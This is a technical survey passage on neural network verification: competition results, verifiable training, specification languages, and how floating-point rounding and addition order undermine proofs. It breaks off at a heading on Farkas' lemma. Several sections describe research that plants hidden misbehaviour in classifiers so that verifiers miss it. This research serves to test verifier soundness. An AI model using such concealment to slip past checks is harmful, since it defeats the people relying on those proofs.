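Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025 the organisers ran the tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks; a benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each team chose one of three equally priced types of rented cloud machine, and the time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours.

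A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong one. It earned nothing if it ran out of time or answered "unknown". Nobody knows the right answer to most instances beforehand, so when two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce an input that violated the property. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

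Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The July 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. NeuralSAT solved almost as many instances as PyRAT but lost points for incorrect answers. Vibecheck was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

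α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. Its results on a selection of benchmarks, with the network sizes that Ladner and colleagues list, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
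| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 100% |
| VGG-16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
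| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

These percentages do not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary network. The teams voted on the regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers also removed the properties that simple bound propagation could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

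SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples with gradients and then computes relaxed bounds, but it never splits. It found most of the known violations, with 1,007 counterexamples compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. Most of the proofs therefore needed a stronger method. On a malware-detection benchmark, though, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so some networks need hardly any splitting.

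The benchmark SAT ReLU turns 3SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks, much like the translation that proves verification NP-hard. α,β-CROWN and three other tools solved all 100 instances, half of which come from puzzles with no solution. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, but PyRAT solved only 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

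*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a comparison of neural network verifiers, found that the leading tools complemented one another and that none was consistently ahead. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not. By 2026, however, α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Running several tools still makes sense for hard instances, since Vibecheck found one more counterexample than α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet.

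### Training networks to be verifiable

The size of network a verifier can handle also depends on how the network was trained. Certified training lowers the error on the training examples, as ordinary training does, but it also lowers an upper bound on the error over a small region around each example. It often calculates this upper bound using the same interval bounds that were too loose for the maximum network. This tends to produce weights for which the bounds are tight, but it makes the network somewhat less accurate.

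A 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained in this way. The smaller network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that the correct label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. With changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proved share to 35.5%, even though the network had been trained for exactly that purpose.

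Even with 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 658 of 10,000 images for the smaller network at 2 steps. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier timed out on 1,433 images and the proved share fell to 60.3%. At 8 steps, however, the two widths had almost the same number of timeouts, 134 and 132, so width alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify.

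### The largest networks

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Each property is that the network gives one image the same label after any change to its pixels within a given limit. Some properties allow changes to a single pixel, others to all 150,528 colour values. When the permitted change is small enough, few neurons are unstable, so the solver needs few case splits. The proofs don't cover other images or larger changes, such as a different camera angle.

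A large parameter count can also make a network seem harder to verify than it is. One benchmark, of specially structured networks called two-level lattices, reaches 67 million parameters, but most of the weights are zero and each network has only two inputs. Five verifiers solved all 32 instances. The networks for databases and video streaming have up to 37 million parameters but at most 308 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved every property.

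Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention to them, are much harder to verify for their size. The two networks in the ViT benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads, and they replace the standard layer normalisation with a simpler component. For 123 of 200 images, α,β-CROWN proved within 100 seconds each that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1 step out of 255. The benchmark excludes images that were easy to prove or easy to attack, so the share among all images could be higher or lower.

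Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images. This result needs independent confirmation, because the competition's organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark contains almost no instances with known counterexamples. On two other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

Attention is hard to bound because queries and keys both depend on the input, so their product is not linear, and because softmax then divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials. If two positions each have a score between −1 and 1, the weight of the first lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no attention weight can exceed 1. Several methods from 2026 aim for tighter bounds on transformers, including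 *Vertex-Softmax*, which optimises softmax exactly, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The property is that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the vectors that represent the input change by a small amount ε. The method uses the network's derivatives to estimate the range of outputs, then enlarges the estimate by a safety factor. At ε = 0.002, it certified 40% of the 50 test inputs. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but random sampling and attacks showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, these checks found no wrong certificates in 450 cases. This is good evidence for those inputs, but it isn't a proof, because the safety factor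 is supported by tests rather than a theorem.

Large language models are far bigger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger network in the ViT benchmark. The difference in what the properties cover probably matters more than the difference in size. Each VGG-16 property covers small changes to one image, and the GPT-2 property covers a single next token. A property of a whole conversation would have to cover thousands of tokens, each dependent on the earlier ones, for every message a user might write.

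More computing power would solve only part of this problem. The computation needed for one round of bound propagation grows roughly with the size of the network, so enough GPUs could probably compute bounds for a very large model. But in a deep network the bounds may be too loose to prove anything, as in the ten-stage maximum network, and the number of splits needed to tighten them can grow exponentially.

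For now, people who want a proof about a language system usually verify a small network attached to it. The safeNLP benchmark contains two classifiers, one of which is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence, derived from the vectors of a separate language model, Sentence-BERT. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the points for many rewordings of it. The property states that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and refuted it for the other 662. The counterexample in a refutation may be a point that matches no actual sentence. A proof covers the classifier's roughly 4,000 parameters but not Sentence-BERT, so a new rewording is covered only if its numbers fall inside the box.

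## In what languages are the properties written?

Verifiers in VNN-COMP read each question from two files. One contains the trained network in ONNX, an open format for moving models between machine-learning programs, and the other contains the property in VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, took the notation for properties from SMT-LIB, the usual input language of SMT solvers. The operator comes first in this notation, so x ≥ 0 becomes (>= x 0). Asking whether the maximum network can return more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 1 takes three lines:

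```
(assert (and (>= X_0 0) (<= X_0 1)))
(assert (and (>= X_1 0) (<= X_1 1)))
(assert (> Y_0 1))
```

X_0 and X_1 stand for the network's inputs and Y_0 for its output. The weights appear only in the ONNX file.

### Four faults in VNN-LIB 1.0

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) criticises the first version of the format for expressing too little and for lacking a formal syntax, types and a semantics (an exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical question).

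Because the language had no formal syntax, developers built verifiers that accept different variants of it. Even the names of variables are unclear. For an input with rows and columns, Demarchi and colleagues allow names with either two indices or one running number. They describe the running number as row-major, which means counting along each row in turn, but their formula numbers the entries down each column. In a matrix with two rows and three columns, the second entry of the first row is therefore X_1 according to the description but X_2 according to the formula.

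Expressive power is limited because a property can refer to only one network with one input and one output. Fairness, monotonicity and equivalence need two networks, or two copies of the same one. Users got around the restriction by merging the two into a single ONNX file. But this meant they verified a file that was not the one deployed, and the verifier could no longer reuse its bounds for one copy in the other.

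A file without types doesn't specify whether its numbers are exact real numbers or the rounded numbers computers use, so two verifiers can give different answers for the same file without either making a mistake.

The lack of semantics can even leave it unclear what the solver should look for. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise-control network that returns an acceleration, with bounds of −3 and 1 marking a safe zone that must contain every output. Cordeiro and colleagues, however, describe VNN-LIB as a format for satisfiability questions, in which the user has to negate the property by hand. On that reading, the solver would take the same bounds and search for just one input that produces an acceleration between −3 and 1. Almost any network has such an input, so the answer "satisfiable" would not show whether the network is safe.

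No format can prevent every mistake of this kind. In the same example, the formula allows accelerations from −3 to 1, but the sentence explaining it gives the range as −1 to 3.

### Declaring networks in VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theory the following year. A query now declares its networks before it states any conditions. The query below checks whether the maximum network, f, is equivalent to the altered network g, whose first output weight is 0.9 instead of 1. (A complete file starts with a line that gives the version number.)

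```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input x1 real [])
  (declare-input x2 real [])
  (declare-output y real []))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input u1 real [])
  (declare-input u2 real [])
  (declare-output v real []))
(assert (and (== x1 u1) (== x2 u2)))
(assert (!= y v))
```

The empty brackets mean that each variable is a single number; for an image, the brackets would contain its dimensions. The last two lines require the inputs to be equal and the outputs to differ. The inputs 2 and 0 satisfy the query, and adding the condition (<= x1 x2) makes the query unsatisfiable.

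The user writes "isomorphic-to f" to declare that g has the same structure as f but may have different weights. For two copies of one network, as in a monotonicity property, the user writes "equal-to" instead. In both cases, the solver can reuse some of what it has learned about one network for the other.

The user chooses an ONNX file for each of the names f and g when starting the solver, so the same query still works after the networks are retrained. A declaration may also name values inside the network. For the maximum network, the user could declare the hidden value h₁ and look for inputs at which it exceeds 0.5. Roy and colleagues suggest using this feature to study attention or the internal codes of an encoder.

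The conditions in a VNN-LIB query may use comparisons, addition, subtraction, multiplication, "and" and "or", but not quantifiers. Every query has the implicit form "there are inputs for which all these conditions hold", so to prove a claim about all inputs, the user still negates it. Properties that need alternating quantifiers, such as surjectivity, cannot be written as VNN-LIB queries.

Each variable has a numeric type, such as a 32-bit floating-point number or an integer, and a comparison may not mix types. A user who chooses the type "real" lets the solver treat the network as an exact function on the real numbers, and accepts that the answer may not hold for the network as a computer runs it. Most existing solvers already treat networks this way, and the new format makes that assumption explicit in the query's type.

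### Network theories

The lack of formal semantics was the hardest of the four faults to repair, because the meaning of a query depends on the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in one sentence without a formula. ONNX also changes between releases.

Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a *network theory*, a set of definitions that a model format has to supply. The main ones are:

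- the numeric types and the values that belong to each type
- the models, the shapes of their inputs and outputs, and a way of referring to values inside them
- for each model and each value it computes, the mathematical function from the inputs to that value
- the meaning of comparison and arithmetic for each type.

These definitions give every query an exact meaning. For any assignment of values to the declared inputs, the functions from the network theory determine the values of all hidden and output variables, so each condition is either true or false. The query is satisfiable if some assignment makes all the conditions true. A change to ONNX requires an update to the network theory but not to VNN-LIB itself.

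This gives VNN-LIB a precise meaning only if someone has defined the meaning of ONNX. A working group began writing a semantics for part of ONNX in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date. They also formalised VNN-LIB 2.0 in Agda, a program that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. The formalisation is good evidence that VNN-LIB's definitions are consistent with each other, but it cannot show that the software running an ONNX file computes the function in the network theory.

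The new features can also be used only with solvers that support them. The standard lets developers declare that their solver accepts only queries about a single network, so they can adopt the new syntax first and add the harder features later. Few solvers may therefore be able to answer a correct query about two networks.

### Property 1 in feet and in network inputs

Even in version 2.0, VNN-LIB can only compare individual numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues note that local robustness for one small image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Vehicle and CAISAR are higher-level languages in which a user can write the short version and have a compiler generate the long one.

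Vehicle is a functional language, in which a specification consists of definitions of functions. With suitable definitions, the first ACAS Xu property could read:

```
property1 = forall x .
  validInput x and distantAndSlow x => score x <= 1500
```

Here x contains the five measurements in their original units. The condition "distantAndSlow" stands for the limits on the distance and the two speeds. The score is for "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing.

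The networks do not receive feet or feet per second. The software around them first normalises each quantity by subtracting a typical value and dividing by the width of a range. Vehicle's tutorial gives these constants as 19,791.091 and 60,261 for the distance, so the threshold of 55,947.691 feet becomes

(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6

The distance is more than ten miles but has three decimal places, probably because someone chose 0.6 first and converted it to feet. The constants for the other quantities come from Alberti's (2024) CAISAR specification in *Use program syntax in ACAS Xu example specification*.

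| Quantity | Condition in original units | Subtract | Divide by | Condition for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | at least 55,947.691 feet | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 0.6 |
| Speed of own aircraft | at least 1,145 feet per second | 650 | 1,100 | at least 0.45 |
| Speed of the intruder | at most 60 feet per second | 600 | 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | 7.519 | 373.95 | at most 3.991 |

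A solver needs the property in the form shown in the last column, but an aviation engineer can check only the form in the second. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. One version of the CAISAR manual left the conversion to the user. It gave the intruder's speed as a number between −0.5 and −0.45, which hardly anyone would recognise as 0 to 60 feet per second.

A conversion written into the specification is visible, but it can still be wrong. Vehicle's tutorial assumes that the speed of the system's own aircraft runs from 0 to 1,200, so it divides by 1,200 where Alberti divides by 1,100. The original ACAS Xu properties give this speed a range of 100 to 1,200, which supports Alberti's figure. The tutorial leaves property 1 as an exercise, and a reader who solved it with the tutorial's constants would convert speeds from 1,145 to 1,200 into network inputs from 0.4125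 to 0.458. For a network trained with a range of 1,100, those inputs correspond to speeds from about 1,104 to 1,154. The proof would miss more than four-fifths of the speeds it is supposed to cover, even though the solver had made no mistake.

Alberti's specification contains a smaller error. It drops the decimals when it subtracts 19,791 from the distance, so the region starts at about 0.6000015 and leaves out a strip roughly one inch wide. This hardly matters for aircraft, but strictly speaking, a proof about this region does not cover the omitted strip.

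Types do not catch such errors because the wrong constants are still valid real numbers. Vehicle's type checker catches other errors, such as a reference to the sixth entry in a list of five. But it cannot detect that the tutorial's comments give the distance in metres while the original properties use feet.

The embedding gap is wider for inputs that aren't quantities. Suppose one of a network's inputs is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A query can require the input to be 0 or 1, but every "or" adds cases for the solver to check. Cordeiro and colleagues report that users usually allow everything from 0 to 1 instead. The solver may then find a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any possible answer.

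### How a specification becomes queries

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) explains how Vehicle's compiler closes the gap. The distance in property 1, written d and measured in feet, is enough to show the steps.

The compiler first negates the property. It then introduces a variable x for the network's input and records the equation x = (d − 19,791.091) / 60,261. A VNN-LIB query can contain only values that belong to the network, and d does not, so the compiler solves the equation for d and replaces d everywhere with 60,261·x + 19,791.091. The condition d ≥ 55,947.691 becomes 60,261·x + 19,791.091 ≥ 55,947.691, or x ≥ 0.6.

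Sometimes the compiler must solve several equations together. If a specification about a and b gives the network the inputs x₀ = a + b and x₁ = a − b, the compiler must find a = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and b = (x₀ − x₁)/2. For an image with 784 pixels, the standard method can take on the order of 784³, or nearly 500 million, steps. The compiler usually avoids this by first looking for one equation that covers the whole image. If it finds none, it solves for separate rows and then separate pixels. In tests on robustness and monotonicity with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

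If the compiler cannot solve for one of the user's variables, it reports an error. A compiler that can solve only linear equations therefore rejects a specification that squares a quantity before passing it to the network. The compiler also rejects every specification in which "for all" and "there is" alternate, since no VNN-LIB query could express the result.

The compiler also removes unnecessary copies of the network. A specification such as "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" applies the network f twice, so a naive translation would give the solver two copies of the network. The compiler checks which inputs must be equal and merges their copies.

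One property can still produce many queries. Daggitt and colleagues report that the ten ACAS Xu properties become 42 queries in about half a second. The extra queries come from alternatives in the negated properties. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, so a violation means that at least one of the other four scores is as low, which gives four queries. Property 8 allows either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. A violation means that each of these two has at least one other score as low, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 queries. Properties 1 to 4 need one query each, property 7 needs two, properties 9 and 10 need four each, and property 6 needs eight because it also covers two separate ranges of angles. All 42 queries must be unsatisfiable for the ten properties to be proved.

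The compiler is one more program that has to be correct. Daggitt and colleagues argue that each of its steps preserves satisfiability if the equation solver is sound, but leave a full formal proof for future work.

CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA, instead extends WhyML, the language of an existing platform for proving ordinary programs correct, according to CAISAR's manual page *acas xu*. Alberti's version of property 1 looks like a short program with a contract. The contract requires a distant, slow intruder and guarantees a score of at most 1,500. The program normalises the input, runs the network and converts the score back to the original scale.

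Daggitt and colleagues object that languages such as CAISAR accept only limited transformations of the inputs and let a property use only one network, and only once. The release notes of CAISAR (2024) list properties of several networks, but only for particular patterns, for which the software generates a merged ONNX file. This automates the old workaround instead of removing it. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR's advantage is that it works with far more solvers than Vehicle and can combine them. Vehicle, by contrast, can pass a proved property to Agda, where the user can prove a claim about a larger program that contains the network. Both languages can read a data set, so a user can require robustness around every image in a file without copying the images into the specification.

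### Specifications as training losses

A network that learns only from examples may violate a property that its designers care about, and a verifier can only report the violation. A differentiable logic uses the specification during training by translating it into a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. Vehicle can compile the same specification into either solver queries or a loss, so the designers do not have to write the property twice and risk the two versions differing.

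One simple translation gives true formulas a loss of 0 and false ones a positive loss. Its rule for comparisons is

loss(x ≤ y) = max(0, x − y)

For example, 3 ≤ 5 has loss 0 and 5 ≤ 3 has loss 2. This loss falls gradually as x approaches y, so training can follow its slope, whereas a truth value would jump from false to true. The translation adds the two losses for "and", because the sum is 0 only when both are 0, and multiplies them for "or", because the product is 0 when at least one is 0.

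The altered maximum network shows how the loss guides training. Let w be its first output weight, now 0.9, and let the specification be x₁ ≤ y. For the inputs 2 and 0, the output is 2w, so the loss is 2 − 2w, which is currently 0.2. Raising w to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.1. At w = 1, the loss is 0 and the network is correct.

This translation preserves only some laws of logic. Reordering or regrouping the parts of an "and" or an "or" doesn't change the loss. But "A and A" has twice the loss of A, so repeating a requirement gives it more weight. "A and (B or C)" is logically equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", yet if A, B and C each have loss 1, the first formula has loss 2 and the second has loss 4. Two engineers who write equivalent specifications may therefore get different networks.

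Using the larger of the two losses for "and" and the smaller for "or" restores both broken laws. But the loss of an "and" then depends only on its worst part, so training does nothing about the other parts until one of them becomes the worst.

Negation causes a different problem, because all true comparisons have loss 0, whether they hold narrowly or by a wide margin, so one cannot calculate the loss of "not A" from the loss of A. The translator can rewrite "not (x ≤ y)" as x > y and give it the loss max(0, y − x). But if x equals y, then x ≤ y and x > y both have loss 0, and so does the contradiction "x ≤ y and x > y". Adding a small margin to the loss for x > y, as in max(0, y − x + 0.01), fixes this, but x > y then has a positive loss even when it is true, if x exceeds y by less than 0.01.

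A low loss does not prove the specification, mainly because the specification must hold for all inputs and training calculates the loss at only finitely many. These inputs come from the data or from a search for violations. If training used only inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂, for example, the altered network would have loss 0 and keep its error. Averaging can also hide a violation. If 999 inputs have loss 0 and one has loss 0.2, the average is only 0.0002.

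Under the first comparison rule, a loss of exactly 0 at every input in the region would prove the property. But showing this is the original verification problem, so the designers still need a verifier after training. Certified training comes closer to a proof, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it usually supports a much narrower range of properties.

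## Does a proof about the formula hold for the network that is deployed?

A solver's result of "unsatisfiable" means that a formula about real numbers has no solution. This result applies to the running software only if the solver made no mistake, the formula matches the model file, and the computer calculates what the formula describes. But computers round, and they may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Most documented failures come from rounding, the order of additions, or bugs in verifiers.

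### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217. The computer therefore rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216, and

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216

gives 0 instead of 1. With 64-bit numbers, which have 53 significant digits, the result is 1.

Bollig's maximum network performs this calculation for the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −16,777,216. Its first neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and rounds the result to 16,777,216. The second neuron returns 0 and the third returns 16,777,216, so the output is 0, although the larger input is 1. The proof that this network returns the maximum of any two real numbers is correct, but the 32-bit program doesn't have that property.

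The size of the error depends on the size of the numbers. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is off by at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. An error that small can change a label only if the top two scores are almost tied.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for such near-ties, images almost exactly ε away from the point where the label changes. A complete verifier may correctly declare such an image robust over the real numbers, while rounding makes the running network give a different label to an image within ε of it. Jia and Rinard found failures of this kind for two verifiers. Zombori and colleagues instead exploited rounding inside the verifier, building networks with a hidden misbehaviour that the verifier failed to detect because of numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver.

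An incomplete verifier's loose bounds leave slack that could absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this idea on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves. If the top score leads every other score by more than L·ε, no input change of size ε can alter the label. With L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for instance, a lead of 2 is enough because the gap can shrink by at most 1.5.

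For three image classifiers running on 32-bit numbers, Murray found inputs that refute the certificates, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. Murray also searched around the certified test images at the distances normally used for these classifiers and found no violations. Murray then altered the weights so that the network computed almost the same function over the real numbers but its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of the approved images, Murray now found an image within the permitted distance that received a different label. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

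Rounding therefore probably does little harm to an ordinarily trained network that uses 32-bit numbers. But a proof over the real numbers cannot show that this is true of a particular network, which matters when someone else supplied the weights.

### The order of additions

The order of addition doesn't affect a sum of real numbers, but it can affect a sum of 32-bit numbers. For example, 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) gives 1, while the same three numbers added in a different order gave 0 above. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. In some environments, the order varies at random.

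Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact real arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output the deployed software can produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they gave a digit classifier hidden behaviour that appears only at a certain numerical precision or with certain orders of addition.

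The classifier labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in its normal state and 0.11% with the hidden behaviour active. One of these networks, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten. With another library on an ordinary processor, the effect was reversed.

The team ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All caught the easiest planted behaviour, but all missed the one that depended on precision and the one that depended on the rarest orders of addition. None of the eight environments the team tried produced one of these orders, but missing that behaviour still leaves a gap in the guarantee, because a practically sound verifier would have to cover every order the software might use. However, the developers of most verifiers claim only theoretical soundness,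 so these failures do not show that the verifiers' proofs about real numbers are wrong.

### The meaning of the model file

The solver and the deployed software may also interpret the network differently, because ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation refers readers to other software, such as NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow, for details of some operations. Even the word "convolution" has two meanings. In mathematics it includes reversing the filter, but most machine-learning libraries don't reverse it. Applied to the values (5, 7), the filter (1, 0) gives 5 without the reversal and 7 with it. A verifier that used the wrong definition would prove a property of a different network from the one deployed.

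Developers of software that runs ONNX files have to choose an answer to such questions. In VNN-COMP 2025, some tools reported counterexamples with missing outputs, or with outputs that differed from those the program onnxruntime gave for the same input. The organisers discarded the reported outputs and used onnxruntime's instead. This rule is sensible for a competition, but it defines the correct output as whatever onnxruntime produces. An engineer who deploys the network with different software needs a separate reason to believe that it agrees with onnxruntime. Roy and colleagues add that people sometimes do not record which version of ONNX they used for verification.

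### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and some of their answers are wrong. Kaulen and colleagues counted the incorrect results in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. They first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they ran it themselves, then did a second count that also accepted inputs that came within 0.000001 of a violation.

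| Tool | Incorrect, exact check | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The organisers introduced the tolerance because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not noticed in earlier years. The tolerance raised the total number of errors from 62 to 495. All 433 additional errors were claimed proofs, since each tool's number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its errors rose. Some of these proofs may be correct over the real numbers, because an input that almost violates a property doesn't refute it. But a property that holds by less than 0.000001 on one machine may well fail on another.

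A clean record in the competition is weak evidence that a verifier has no bugs, because a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks that contain known counterexamples and were trained so that the usual gradient-based attacks miss them. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Its networks are fairly small, so it can't reveal bugs that appear only in larger networks.

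### Accounting for rounding

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding outwards, that is, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 lies between the 32-bit numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 from both leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the true result, 1, and the computer's result, 0. The extra work is small, but the intervals widen and may become too wide to prove the property.

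Outward rounding guarantees correct bounds for the deployed network only if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the network. For example, every step of the sum 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 is exact from left to right, so the verifier gets an interval that contains only 2. A computer that starts with 16,777,216 and then adds the ones separately rounds each of them away and returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound when computed in the deployed order and can fail otherwise. They suspect that finding the worst order for a given sum is NP-hard.

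A cruder bound holds for any order of addition. The error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, so the bound for the four numbers above is about 6, which covers both 0 and 2.

Murray builds on classical error bounds of this kind. The new check requires the top score to lead by more than L·ε + E, where E bounds how much rounding can change the gap between the scores, for the given input and every other input within ε. For most of the networks tested, this check certifies only slightly fewer images. The share certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10, whose larger inputs lead to larger error bounds. Measuring the actual deviation with a 64-bit copy of the network, and combining the measurement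 with the proved bounds, raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. One check took at most 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

With 64-bit numbers, accounting for rounding eliminated no certificates, but with 16-bit numbers the method certified nothing. A 16-bit operation can be off by one part in 2,048, and a neuron in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, so the error bound exceeds the combined size of the terms being added.

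Another verifier, ERAN, allows for rounding error in every multiplication, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. On a graphics processor, its 32-bit mode proved robustness for 90.46% of the correctly classified MNIST images on one network, but for at most 0.02% of the images on each of four other networks.

### Exact bits and whole numbers

A bit-exact translation models the program, including every rounding step. Each 32-bit number becomes 32 Boolean variables, and each addition or multiplication becomes a formula that relates the bits of the result to the bits of the inputs. For the maximum network, a solver using this translation could find the failure at (1, −16,777,216), which a solver for real arithmetic cannot find. But even one multiplication requires a large formula, and a network contains thousands or millions of multiplications.

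*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural-network code. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375 in its best setting, but it also reported 69 violations that did not exist. In its best setting, ESBMC made no mistakes and settled 162 tasks, but it ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. In every setting, PeSCo reported at least ten false properties as true, so a verifier that models the bits can still have bugs of its own.

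A designer can also change the network to make its arithmetic easier to verify. A quantised network stores its weights and values with few bits, often as whole numbers with a fixed scale. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, and a 32-bit whole number can hold 16,777,217 exactly. The network still rounds when it rescales values between layers, but the rounding error has a fixed limit. Szász and colleagues mention quantisation as an interesting route to practical soundness. Quantisation may reduce the network's accuracy. It also changes the function the network computes, so the proof has to be about the quantised version, including its rounding steps.

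### Certificates from Farkas' lemma

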